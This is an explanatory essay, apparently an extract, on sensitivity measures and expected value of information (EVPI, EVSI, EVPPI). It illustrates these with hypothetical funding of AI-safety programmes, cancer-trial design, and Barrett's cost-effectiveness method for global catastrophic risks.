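Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $u$ is a set of inputs that come before $i$, $|u|$ is its size, and $c(u)$ is the share of the variance that $u$ explains.

When the two abilities always go together, whichever comes first in the order gets 100% and the other gets nothing, so each averages 50%. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 100%, which makes them much easier to read. But calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation. The loss-of-control tree has 17 different inputs, which can be ordered in about 356 trillion ways. Iooss and Prieur describe an algorithm that uses a random sample of orders instead.

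Two very different situations can have identical Shapley effects. In the original example, where the abilities are independent, whichever ability comes first gets one third and the other gets two thirds, so each again averages 50%. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists among the method's limitations that it can't separate the effect of an interaction from the effect of dependence between inputs. The difference matters to a company planning research, because one test is enough if the abilities always go together, but the company may have to test for both if they are independent.

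### Moving the estimate and changing the decision

All these measures describe the model's output, but an input can change that output a lot without changing the best decision. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, give the example of three possible sites for storing nuclear waste in Switzerland. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. A factor that raised this probability equally at all three sites would rank first in a tornado diagram but give no reason to prefer one site. A factor with a smaller effect, at only one site, might change the choice.

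Decisions that use a limit on acceptable risk raise the same difficulty. If a regulator would allow a system only when the chance of losing control was below 5%, varying any one input in the preprint's tornado diagram would not change the decision, since even the longest bar goes no lower than 8.2%. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, therefore combine risk achievement worth, risk reduction worth and the acceptable limit in a single measure. Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith (2018), in *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance*, argue that designers in particular need to know whether a component's failure or success could turn an acceptance into a rejection.

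Straub and colleagues show that Sobol indices match the value of information in one special case, when someone chooses a quantity, such as the capacity of a system, and the loss grows with the square of the gap between that capacity and the demand. An input's first-order index then equals the value of learning that input divided by the value of learning all of them. This result doesn't apply to deciding whether to release an AI system, because that is a choice between two actions.

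A high score also doesn't show that research would help. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates, calculating Birnbaum importance, and then spending most of the effort on better data for the events that score highest. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting time on events that hardly matter, but research can't improve our knowledge of some high-scoring inputs. Some depend on chance, like the highest water level that a levee will face. Others are already known. For example, the company can see from its own logs that the monitor is off for maintenance 6% of the time. Shortening the maintenance might lower the risk considerably, but the company would gain nothing from measuring it again.

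## Calculating what it is worth to learn something

An analyst can also waste money finding out facts that nobody knows yet, if those facts wouldn't change anyone's decision. To calculate the value of learning something, decision theorists compare the choice a person would make now with the choices they would make after learning it.

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two programmes to reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe. (The figures are invented.) Programme A promotes the use of a safety technique that works on today's AI systems. If the technique also works on stronger systems, which the foundation thinks is 60% likely, A cuts the probability of catastrophe by 2.0 percentage points. If it doesn't, A achieves nothing. Programme B cuts the probability by 1.0 point either way.

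| | Technique carries over (0.6) | Technique doesn't (0.4) | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Programme B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Whichever is better | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

With no further research the foundation should choose A, for an expected cut of 1.2 points. If it could learn the truth about the technique first, it would choose A in the first case and B in the second, and could expect 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.6 points. The difference, 0.4 points, is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). Writing $\theta$ for everything uncertain and $b_a(\theta)$ for the benefit of option $a$, the general formula is

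$$\text{EVPI} = E\bigl[\max_a b_a(\theta)\bigr] - \max_a E\bigl[b_a(\theta)\bigr].$$

In the first term, the foundation learns $\theta$ before picking the best option, while in the second it picks the option with the best average before learning $\theta$.

All of the 0.4 comes from the right-hand case, which has a 40% chance of occurring and in which the foundation switches from A to B and gains one point. In the other case the news confirms its choice of A, so it gains nothing. Information has value only if some possible finding would change the choice. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, illustrate this rule with a policy that halves air pollution from traffic. The authorities will adopt the policy only if they expect it to prevent more than 500 strokes a year, and the model's estimate is 375, with a range of about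 120 to 800. If research showed the true number to be 200, they would still reject the policy. If it showed 600, they would adopt it instead, and the gain would be the 100 strokes prevented each year beyond the 500 they require.

The EVPI also depends on how close the two programmes are in expected value. If the foundation were 95% sure that the technique carried over, the EVPI would be only 0.05 points, because the foundation would almost certainly learn what it already expected. If it were only 20% sure, it would choose B from the start, and the EVPI would be 0.2 points. The EVPI is highest, at 0.5 points, when the probability is 50% and the two programmes have the same expected value.

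### A study that can be wrong

No real study would settle the matter. Suppose the foundation can pay for one that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the technique carries over. A positive result could be correct (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) or mistaken (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). Bayes' rule gives the probability that the technique carries over after a positive result:

$$P(\text{carries over} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.48}{0.48 + 0.08} \approx 0.86.$$

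After a negative result, the same calculation gives 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or about 0.27.

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance the technique carries over | Expected cut from A | Expected cut from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.56 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 1.0 |
| Negative | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

The foundation would choose A after a positive result and B after a negative one. Its expected cut is 0.56 × 1.71 + 0.44 × 1.0, or 1.4 points, which is 0.2 more than it could expect without the study. That 0.2 is the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI). For a study that will produce some data $Z$,

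$$\text{EVSI} = E_Z\Bigl[\max_a E\bigl[b_a(\theta) \mid Z\bigr]\Bigr] - \max_a E\bigl[b_a(\theta)\bigr].$$

In this example the EVSI is the study's accuracy minus 0.6, so it falls to zero for a study that is right 60% of the time. Such a study is more accurate than a coin toss, but even after a negative result A would look no worse than B, so the foundation would have no reason to switch. An EVSI can't be negative, because the foundation can ignore the result. In practice, people sometimes act on results they should ignore. If the foundation believed the study was 80% accurate when it was really 55% accurate, and switched to B after a negative result, it would achieve 1.15 points on average, less than with no study.

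No study can be worth more than perfect information, so analysts often calculate the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) first. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, an analysis of treatments for a pituitary tumour, starts with the EVPI and estimates the value of learning particular parameters or running particular studies only if the EVPI suggests that more research could be worthwhile.

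### Subtracting the cost

The *expected net benefit of sampling* is the EVSI minus the cost of the study. To calculate it, the foundation has to put a dollar value on a percentage point of catastrophe risk, and that value is contentious. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, cites published values for preventing a global catastrophe that range from $10 billion to infinity, and uses cost-effectiveness instead to avoid choosing one. At $10 billion, a percentage point is worth $100 million and the study is worth $20 million.

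The foundation can use the same calculation to decide how much research to buy. Suppose it can repeat the study as often as it likes for $3 million each time, and that the studies' errors are independent.

| Number of studies | EVSI (points) | EVSI ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 20.0 | 3 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 0.232 | 23.2 | 6 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 29.6 | 9 | 20.6 |
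| 4 | 0.311 | 31.1 | 12 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 0.342 | 34.2 | 15 | 19.2 |

Buying three studies is best. The second adds little by itself because, if it contradicts the first, the two cancel out and the foundation chooses A, as it would with no studies. The third is useful because it breaks such ties. But if all the studies shared one flaw and always agreed, the EVSI would stay at 0.2 however many the foundation bought.

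A foundation with a fixed budget can decide whether to fund the study without putting a price on a catastrophe. If the study is funded from the programme's budget and the programme's effect shrinks in proportion, a study that takes 5% of the budget leaves an expected cut of 0.95 × 1.4 = 1.33 points. This is still more than the 1.2 points expected without the study. The study is worthwhile only if it takes less than a seventh of the budget.

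### A large uncertainty that is worth nothing to resolve

A second unknown is how many AI companies will take up whatever the foundation pays for. Both programmes are 50% less effective if few do and 50% more effective if many do. The two cases are equally likely, so the averages stay at 1.2 and 1.0.

| | Few companies | Many companies |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Programme B | 0.5 | 1.5 |

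Suppose the foundation's analyst draws a tornado diagram of what its best choice would achieve. The bar for take-up runs from 0.6 to 1.8 points, and the bar for the technique runs from 1.0 (where the foundation would use B) to 2.0. Take-up has the longer bar, so an analyst going by the diagram would study take-up first. (A diagram for A alone would put the technique first, with a bar from 0 to 2.0, while in a diagram for B alone take-up would have the only bar.)

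But A stays ahead of B in both columns, so no finding about take-up would change the choice. The value of learning one parameter, or one group of parameters, is the *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI). If $\varphi$ is the parameter in question,

$$\text{EVPPI}_\varphi = E_\varphi\Bigl[\max_a E\bigl[b_a(\theta) \mid \varphi\bigr]\Bigr] - \max_a E\bigl[b_a(\theta)\bigr].$$

For take-up, the first term is the average of 0.6 and 1.8, which is 1.2. The second term is also 1.2, so the EVPPI is zero. The EVPPI for the technique is still 0.4. Take-up is like the erosion factor common to all three Swiss waste sites, except that here we can calculate exactly what studying it is worth.

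That changes if the foundation could spend the money elsewhere. Suppose it could fund pandemic preparations, which it values as highly as a 0.8-point cut in AI risk and which don't depend on AI companies. Without research, A is still the best choice. But if the foundation learned that few companies would take up its AI programmes, it would move the money to pandemics and get 0.8 rather than 0.6. The expectation rises to (0.8 + 1.8)/2 = 1.3, and the EVPPI for take-up rises from zero to 0.1. Because the value of research depends on the available options, an analyst has to list them, including spending the money on something else, before deciding what to research.

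The values of learning about separate parameters don't generally add up. With the third option available, learning about both the technique and take-up is worth 0.46 points, less than the sum of their separate values, 0.4 and 0.1. The combined value can also be higher than the sum. If pandemic preparation were worth only 0.55 points, learning about take-up alone would again be worth nothing, because A would give 0.6 even in the bad case. But if the foundation had already learned that the technique didn't carry over, it would switch from B, at 0.5, to pandemic preparation on learning that take-up would be low. Learning both would then be worth 0.41, slightly more than the 0.4 for the technique alone. So if one study would inform several parameters, the analyst should calculate their EVPPI as a group.

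*Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* (Madan, Ades and colleagues, 2014) points out that an EVPPI is an upper limit on the value of any study of the parameters it covers. A low EVPPI can therefore rule a study out, but a high one doesn't guarantee that anyone can design a study that captures much of that value.

### Doing the calculation for a large tree

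A table is enough for two unknowns, but a fault tree with dozens of uncertain inputs needs a Monte Carlo simulation that calculates the benefit of each option in every run. To get the EVPI, the analyst takes the benefit of the best option in each run, averages these benefits over all the runs, and subtracts the average benefit of the option that does best overall. This takes hardly any work beyond the simulation.

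The EVPPI is harder to calculate because it has an expectation inside the maximum. The obvious method is a *nested simulation*. An outer loop draws a value for the parameter of interest. An inner loop holds that value fixed, draws all the other inputs many times, and averages the benefit of each option. The computer records the highest of these averages, then repeats the process with a new value from the outer loop.

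This can take an enormous number of runs. In *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013) describe a typical medical model that simulates 10,000 patients per run. With 1,000 outer and 1,000 inner draws, the analyst must simulate 10 billion patients (the paper gives 100 billion, apparently by mistake). According to *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016), if the analyst divides the runs equally between the loops, the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of runs. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many runs, compared with four times for an ordinary simulation.

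Nested simulation also tends to overestimate the value of information. If the inner loop is short, its averages are noisy, and the highest average is often too high by chance. The best choice between two equal options will then seem to depend on the parameter. In one of Strong and colleagues' test cases, a choice between two drugs, learning how well each drug worked was worth £248 per patient. A nested simulation with 1,000 outer and 10 inner draws estimated it at £352.

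Their shortcut does away with the inner loop. The analyst runs one ordinary simulation, drawing all the inputs together, and plots the benefit of an option against the parameter of interest, with one point per run. The points scatter because the other inputs vary too. A flexible curve through the middle of the scatter estimates the average benefit at each value of the parameter, which is what the inner loop was for. Writing $\hat g_a$ for the curve for option $a$, and $\varphi_n$ for the parameter's value in run $n$ of $N$,

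$$\text{EVPPI}_\varphi \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_a \hat g_a(\varphi_n) - \max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat g_a(\varphi_n).$$

The analyst can simplify this, without changing the answer, by working with the difference between options. For the foundation's original two programmes, this is A's lead over B in each run. The technique either carries over or doesn't, so the "curve" is just two averages. A leads by an average of 1.0 point in the runs where the technique carries over and trails by 1.0 in the others, so learning whether it carries over can reverse the order. If the analyst sorts the same runs by take-up, A's average lead is 0.1 points when take-up is low and 0.3 when it is high. A leads in both cases, so the EVPPI for take-up is zero.

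In the drug example, the shortcut gave about £235 from 10,000 runs, with a standard error of £16 or £17 depending on the type of curve. Strong and colleagues estimate that a nested simulation would have needed about 10 million runs to do as well. The faster type of curve took less than a second to fit.

The method extends to the EVSI. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, report that analysts had published only a few such calculations because nested simulation required so much computation. With the regression method, the computer simulates a study result for each run, based on that run's parameter values, and the analyst uses these results in place of the parameters when fitting the curve. If the foundation wanted to estimate a failure rate from 50 tests, a run with a true rate of 0.3 might produce 17 failures. The curve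 then shows what the foundation should expect from each programme after seeing 17 failures.

Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015), in *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*, compared the available methods and judged regression the best for calculating the EVPPI efficiently. But regression is much harder with six parameters than with one, especially if the parameters interact. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues needed more than 5,000 runs of their pollution model when several parameters were of interest, and they warn that no form of regression is reliable in every case. Regression also takes the model as given, so if the tree lacks a route to catastrophe, even a perfectly calculated EVPPI will be the value of learning a parameter in the wrong tree.

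### How medicine uses it

Health economists use these methods more than anyone else. Their unit of benefit is the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), equal to one year in full health. They price each QALY, at about £20,000 to £30,000 in England, subtract the cost of treatment, and multiply the result by the number of people the decision affects, so a small value per person can become a large total. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* estimated the EVPI for an online programme for new university students at £39 per person, or £18.3 million across the 464,891 people who started university in Britain in 2012.

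Such calculations have guided public spending on a large trial. Many people with early breast cancer have chemotherapy that does them little good, and several competing genetic tests are meant to identify who could do without it. The British trial OPTIMA was designed to evaluate this kind of testing, but including every test at full scale would have been very expensive. Stein (2016) lists choosing between the tests as one of the aims of the trial's preliminary phase, which recruited about 300 patients with funding from Britain's National Institute for Health Research.

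Hall's *Value of Information Analysis of Multiparameter Tests for Chemotherapy* found an 86% probability that testing was cost-effective. The tests' estimated gains all fell between 0.17 and 0.20 QALYs per patient, so ranking them by expected benefit would have been little better than guessing. But research into one of them, Prosigna, had the highest value. The preliminary phase had mainly used another test, Oncotype DX, and the investigators switched to Prosigna for the main trial. The record of the study, *OPTIMA prelim*, calls this the biggest change in the design.

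The results of the main trial came out in June 2026. According to a 2026 UBC News article about Prosigna, which researchers at the university helped to invent, the trial involved more than 4,400 patients, and those aged 40 and over with a low Prosigna score did almost equally well with and without chemotherapy. The trial was clearly worth running, but it is harder to say whether Prosigna was the best test to choose, because nobody ran the same trial with the other tests. *The use of early decision modelling and value of information analysis*, an account of the preliminary work, acknowledges that the modelling results depended heavily on assumptions the analysts couldn't avoid so early on, and that they had difficulty explaining the method to the trial's managers.

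*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports a less encouraging experiment at SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials. Members of SWOG's executive committee scored nine proposed trials before and after seeing estimates of their value, which ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.5 billion. The estimates included the cost of treatment, and some investigators complained that expensive drugs were counting against their proposals. Eight of the nine scores changed, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection, and the size of the change was not significantly related to the estimate. By the method's own rule, the estimates had no value for those nine decisions because they changed none of them. They did change the committee's ranking of the proposals, which could have mattered if it had only had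 enough money to fund some of them.

In both cases the analysts could use earlier trials and patient records. A foundation choosing between programmes A and B would have to get its 60% from expert judgement, and any error in that figure would carry over into the EVPI.

### What it costs to wait

The calculation so far assumes that the foundation loses nothing by waiting for its study. In reality, neither programme runs until the result arrives. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, another medical analysis, subtracts from the EVSI both the cost of the research and the loss from acting later.

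Suppose the benefits of both programmes would come evenly over the next ten years, so that each year of waiting loses a tenth of them. If the study takes a year, the foundation can expect 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 points. That is only 0.06 more than it would get by starting A today, so the delay removes most of the study's value of 0.2. If the study takes two years, the foundation can expect 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 points and would do better to start A immediately. The study is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about 17 months. Perfect information would be worth waiting for up to two and a half years.

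These figures assume that the danger is spread evenly over time. If half the benefit would come in the first year, a one-year wait would cut the 1.4 to 0.7, below the 1.2 available now. A foundation that expects the most dangerous period soon should therefore be less willing to wait for research than one that expects it in ten years, even if they agree about everything else.

The foundation may be able to act and learn at the same time, by starting A today, running the study alongside, and switching to B if the result is negative. If switching loses none of B's remaining benefit, the first year of A brings 0.12 points and the other nine years bring 1.26, for a total of 1.38, nearly all of the 1.4. But switching usually loses some of it, because by then the foundation may have hired the wrong people and signed long contracts. After a negative result, A would still be worth 0.55 of what it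 would have been worth had the technique been certain to give one full point. So if switching destroyed more than about 45% of B's remaining benefit, the foundation would stay with A whatever the study found, and the study would again be worthless.

Suppose, finally, that the foundation can leave B at any time but can't leave A after starting it. Starting with B and switching to A if the result is positive gives 0.1 points in the first year and 1.26 afterwards, or 1.36 in all. Committing to A today gives 1.2. The foundation should begin with B, even though B looks worse on present evidence, because it can then act on what it learns.

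## Using value of information to choose research

A foundation that could fund work on AI, asteroids, pandemics or nuclear war has to decide which of these risks to study before it commits to any of them. Barrett designed his 2017 version of the EVPI for that decision.

Barrett scores each option by how much it reduces the annual probability of a global catastrophe per dollar. Analysts usually convert lives into money with the *value of a statistical life*, a standard price for preventing one death. He doubts that this price makes sense when civilisation is at stake. The full harm is also very hard to estimate, because it depends on how people would react and how much damage society could take before it collapsed.

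If all global catastrophes are equally bad, severity multiplies every option's score by the same number, so it cancels out when the options are compared. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, caution that some catastrophes are worse than others and that it is debatable whether severity still cancels out if it is infinite.

The formula is

$$\text{CEEVPI} = E\left[c_s^b\,\frac{p_0^a - p_s^a}{p_0^b - p_s^b} - c_s^a\right],$$

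where CEEVPI stands for the cost-effectiveness-based expected value of perfect information. Its terms are:

- $p_0$, the annual probability of a catastrophe if nobody does anything new
- $p_s$, the annual probability under the most cost-effective option, $s$
- $c_s$, the cost of that option
- $b$ and $a$, which mark values before and after the research (the best option may differ between them)

The fraction is the risk reduction after the research divided by the reduction before it. Multiplying it by the old option's cost gives what the later reduction would have cost at the old price per unit. Subtracting what the later reduction will actually cost gives the most the funder could pay for the research without getting worse value overall.

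Suppose the best option before the research costs $10 billion and lowers the annual probability of catastrophe by one in a million. The research then shows that another option, costing $12 billion, lowers it by three in a million. At the first option's cost per unit of risk reduction, that would have cost $30 billion, so the research was worth up to $18 billion. This method values the research in dollars without requiring a dollar value for a catastrophe.

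Barrett leaves out budget limits, and with a fixed budget the most cost-effective project isn't always the right one to fund. Say a funder has $10 million. One project costs $6 million and achieves 9 units of risk reduction. Two others cost $5 million each and achieve 6 units each. The first achieves the most per dollar, but funding it leaves too little for either of the others. Funding the other two achieves 12 units in total. Baum and Barrett point out that this is the *knapsack problem* from operations research, in which a traveller chooses the most valuable set of items that fits in one bag.

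### Asteroids, food stockpiles and nuclear war

Barrett's worked example covers two ways of reducing three risks: asteroids and comets that telescopes can easily see, dark comets that they can't, and nuclear war. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion, and would help only against the visible asteroids and comets. Storing a year's food for seven billion people, at $0.70 per person per day, would cost about $1,800 billion but would help after any of the three disasters. Barrett assumed each option was between 10% and 90% effective against each risk it addresses, and ran the model 10,000 times.

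| | Tracking and deflection | Food stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7.5 billion | $1,800 billion |
| Cut in annual probability per $1 billion, with nuclear war | 4 in 100 million | 10 in 100 million |
| Cut in annual probability per $1 billion, without nuclear war | 4 in 100 million | 0.2 in 100 million |
| Chance of being the better value, with nuclear war | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of being the better value, without nuclear war | 0.999 | 0.001 |

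Nuclear war makes up about 98% of the total risk in this model, so including it makes the food stockpiles about fifty times as valuable. An agency responsible only for asteroids would choose tracking, while a government responsible for all three risks would choose food, even if they agreed on every estimate.

In Barrett's model, perfect information was worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. Barrett calls the model notional, and its asteroid figures don't include the latest surveys. Recalculating from his inputs suggests that both values come entirely from runs in which another option beat the one that is usually best. Without nuclear war, that happened in only about ten of the 10,000 runs, and perfect information was worth some $400 billion on average in each of them. A new simulation with different random numbers could therefore give a noticeably different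 figure.

The per-dollar rule also leaves out the difference in scale. When nuclear war is included, the stockpiles would on average lower the total risk by about 640 times as much as tracking would. A funder who switched to tracking because research showed it to be better value would spend far less, but would also reduce the risk by much less. Barrett suggests buying the most cost-effective option first, then the next, until the budget runs out. If a funder could afford both, the research would change only which one they bought first.

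The calculation leaves out AI. Including AI risk would not change the ranking if neither option protected against it, and Baum and Barrett note that a superintelligence might kill everyone regardless of how resilient society was. Including a programme that reduces AI risk could change the ranking. To match the stockpiles' value for money, a $1 billion programme would have to lower the annual probability of catastrophe by one in ten million. For someone who puts the annual risk from AI at one in a thousand, that means removing one ten-thousandth of the risk. No experiment could detect so small an effect, so the comparison would depend on judgement.

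### Research that leaves the choice unchanged

Barrett writes that research can be worth paying for even if the best option is expected to stay the same, provided it is cheap enough and reduces uncertainty enough. This contradicts the usual rule that information has value only if some possible finding would change the choice.

His appendix derives the formula by finding the price $w$ at which the research stops paying for itself:

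$$\frac{E[p_0^b]-E[p_s^b]}{E[c_s^b]} = \frac{E[p_0^a]-E[p_s^a]}{E[c_s^a]+E[w]}.$$

Suppose the funder would choose the same option whatever the research found. The research may show that this option works better or worse than expected, but a funder who expected good news should already have raised the estimate. The average estimate after the research therefore equals the estimate before it, and $E[w]$ is zero, as under the usual rule.

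The problem is in the appendix's last step, which turns these separate averages into the average of a single ratio. Barrett justifies this by saying that the operations are linear, but division isn't. For example, an option might cost $12 billion and reduce the risk by either one unit or three, with equal probability. If the analyst draws the "before" and "after" values separately, the four equally likely ratios are 1, 1/3, 3 and 1, which average 1.33. The formula then values the research at $4 billion, although the funder would do the same thing either way. Using the average reduction of two units in both places gives a ratio of 1 and a value of zero.

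The published figures of $2 billion and $400 million don't seem to contain this error. Barrett's software keeps the same sampled values throughout each run, so the ratio is exactly 1 whenever the option stays the same.

His claim does hold for research that improves the option. If engineers found a way to store the food at half the price, they would save $900 billion for a funder who was going to buy the stockpiles anyway. An EVPI excludes that saving because it measures only what a funder gains by choosing better among options that already exist.

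### Maps and models of AI risk

A similar calculation for AI needs a model of how research would affect the risk. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to build one. The project began with a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that mapped some of the *cruxes* in the debate, the disagreements on which people's conclusions depend. The team reviewed the literature, consulted experts and drew a much larger map.

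The map begins with analogies and general expectations about AI. It then covers routes to high-level machine intelligence, how quickly abilities might grow, and whether training could produce a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues some goal, possibly not the intended one. Another part covers how safety research would affect these questions, and the last covers ways people could lose control.

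The team also built a first software version that accepts probabilities. One planned use was to see how the payoff from a safety strategy would change if hardware improved faster than expected. Valuing research with such a model would also require a list of programmes, their costs, and what each would achieve on each branch. Two funders who disagree about mesa-optimisers can use the map to see which of their other disagreements follow from that one. The value of studying that question depends on whether an answer would change what either of them funds.

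*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 article from the same project, quantifies Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, the software Barrett used. Users set six probabilities with sliders or choose the estimates of people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. They can then weigh the result against broader considerations, such as the poor record of predictions about new technology.

The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15%. But the model can also fit a distribution to their answers, and under that distribution there is an even chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%. The model draws the six answers independently, which lowers the median, as it did in Bates's survey, so the article recommends using the mean for decisions. The article also suggests treating the spread as a sign of how far new information might move someone's estimate.

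The article lists estimating the value of policies among the advantages of this approach, but it doesn't estimate the value of any. On Carlsmith's figures, a programme that lowered the probability of his third premise from 40% to 36% would cut the total risk by a tenth, or about 0.5 percentage points. So would one that lowered the probability of his fifth premise from 40% to 36%. Research into when advanced AI becomes feasible, his first premise, would change the estimated benefit of both programmes equally, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them. Research into whether each programme would achieve its four-point reduction could help, but none of the six probabilities covers that.

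Building these models by hand is slow. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system that uses AI to extract probabilistic models from written arguments. As a check, two people extracted models by hand from two papers, including Carlsmith's. The structures converged but the probabilities varied. Such a system may therefore be more useful for comparing arguments than for supplying the numbers for a value-of-information calculation.

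### Questions that would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute started with people's existing beliefs, which research might change. Between May 2022 and October 2023, it interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100 and named plausible events that would substantially change their estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give to extinction if it did or didn't happen.

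*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes its trees as simplified Bayesian networks. It scores each question by its "value of information", meaning how far a forecaster expects the answer to shift their belief. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% and gives a certain event a 10% chance of happening. They would raise their estimate to 23% if the event happens and lower it to 3% if it doesn't. The average shift is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 percentage points. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance would score very low even if it raised the estimate to 50%.

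The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Here are some of the leading questions from each group, with their scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
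| Will AI systems take away many people's rights or access to services? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue will deep learning bring in? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will an effort to align superintelligence succeed? | Forecasting site | 0.28% |
| Who will win a well-known bet on the Turing test? | Forecasting site | 0.27% |

The second question has precise conditions, one of which is that AI systems stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The exact ratios are uncertain because only eight forecasters provided the scores. The Forecasting Research Institute also lists the labour required as a main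 drawback, since the process took more than 20 interviews.

Unlike an EVPI, this score doesn't refer to any decision. For the forecaster at 5%, suppose programme A removes a fifth of the risk and programme B a tenth. A is better whether the risk is 23% or 3%, so a question that shifts the forecast by 3.6 points on average has no value for choosing between them. Now suppose nobody will use a safety technique unless a foundation pays for it. Learning whether the technique works on stronger systems might not change the forecast, but it could determine which programme the foundation funds.

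As with take-up, the answer gains some value if the foundation could spend the money on pandemic preparation instead, which is worth 0.8 points. At an AI risk of 3%, A would achieve only 0.6 points, so the foundation would switch. The expected benefit rises from 1.0 points to 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.18 points. The answer is therefore worth 0.18 points, far less than the 3.6-point shift.

A forecast conditional on an event also doesn't show how the event would affect the risk. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if there were a *warning shot*, a serious but survivable AI incident. One reader found this surprising, because such an incident might push governments to act. The incident would be evidence that AI is dangerous, which raises the forecast, but it might also prompt a response that lowers the risk. A funder deciding whether to publicise incidents needs an estimate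 of the second effect alone.

In a related project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Comparing how each side would react to the same events shows which questions matter most to each. But a question whose answer would bring the sides closer together may not be the best one to fund. If a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 20% both think programme A would remove twice as much of the risk as programme B, they already agree on which to choose.

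Barrett's calculation, the Analytica article and the conditional trees do not estimate how much a portfolio of AI research would improve a funder's decisions.

### Who would act on the results

Barrett's method is easiest to apply to a single, very well-funded decision-maker whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk cheaply. He acknowledges that no such decision-maker exists. NASA has programmes for particular risks, foundations have limited budgets, and companies affect society's resilience through decisions they make for other reasons.

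A study is worth less if few people will act on it. Suppose a study would be worth 0.2 points to someone who controlled all the spending on two programmes. If only the people who control a quarter of the spending would follow the results, it is worth about 0.05 points.

Having many decision-makers can also lead to too little research. If a study costs $20 million and would save each of ten foundations $4 million, none of them will pay for it alone, although it would save them $40 million in total.

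Barrett replies that a clear ranking could still influence government budgets, researchers' choices and companies' voluntary efforts. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives an encouraging example from California, where 22 organisations disagreed about what to do with old oil platforms. After analysts introduced a shared model, 20 of the organisations agreed on one plan, and the state legislature made it law. That dispute was easier to settle than one about AI, though, because the platforms already existed and people could inspect them.

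In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, Baum is less optimistic. Some decisions leave no time for analysis, and some officials don't want it or have no mandate to deal with unlikely global disasters. He admits he and others in the field have often spent too much time on analysis and too little with the people who might use it. He recommends talking to them before and during the work, which would also help an analyst learn which options they are really considering.

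### Results that do harm, and options nobody has listed

A foundation can ignore a study's results, but other people may use them. Research into why a safety technique fails on stronger systems might also show developers how to make those systems more capable.

Suppose a study is worth 0.2 points to a foundation but has a 10% chance of speeding up a dangerous system and adding 3 points of risk. The expected harm is 0.3 points, which exceeds the benefit. The foundation can decide separately whether to publish. If it shared the results only with safety teams, the benefit might fall to 0.15 points and the chance of harm to 2%, leaving a net gain of 0.09 points. The chance of harm is hard to estimate before anyone knows what the study will find.

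Faster progress might also bring benefits. Baum and Barrett note that a superintelligence with safe goals could help prevent other catastrophes, so whether to launch one depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. A complete calculation would have to include both effects.

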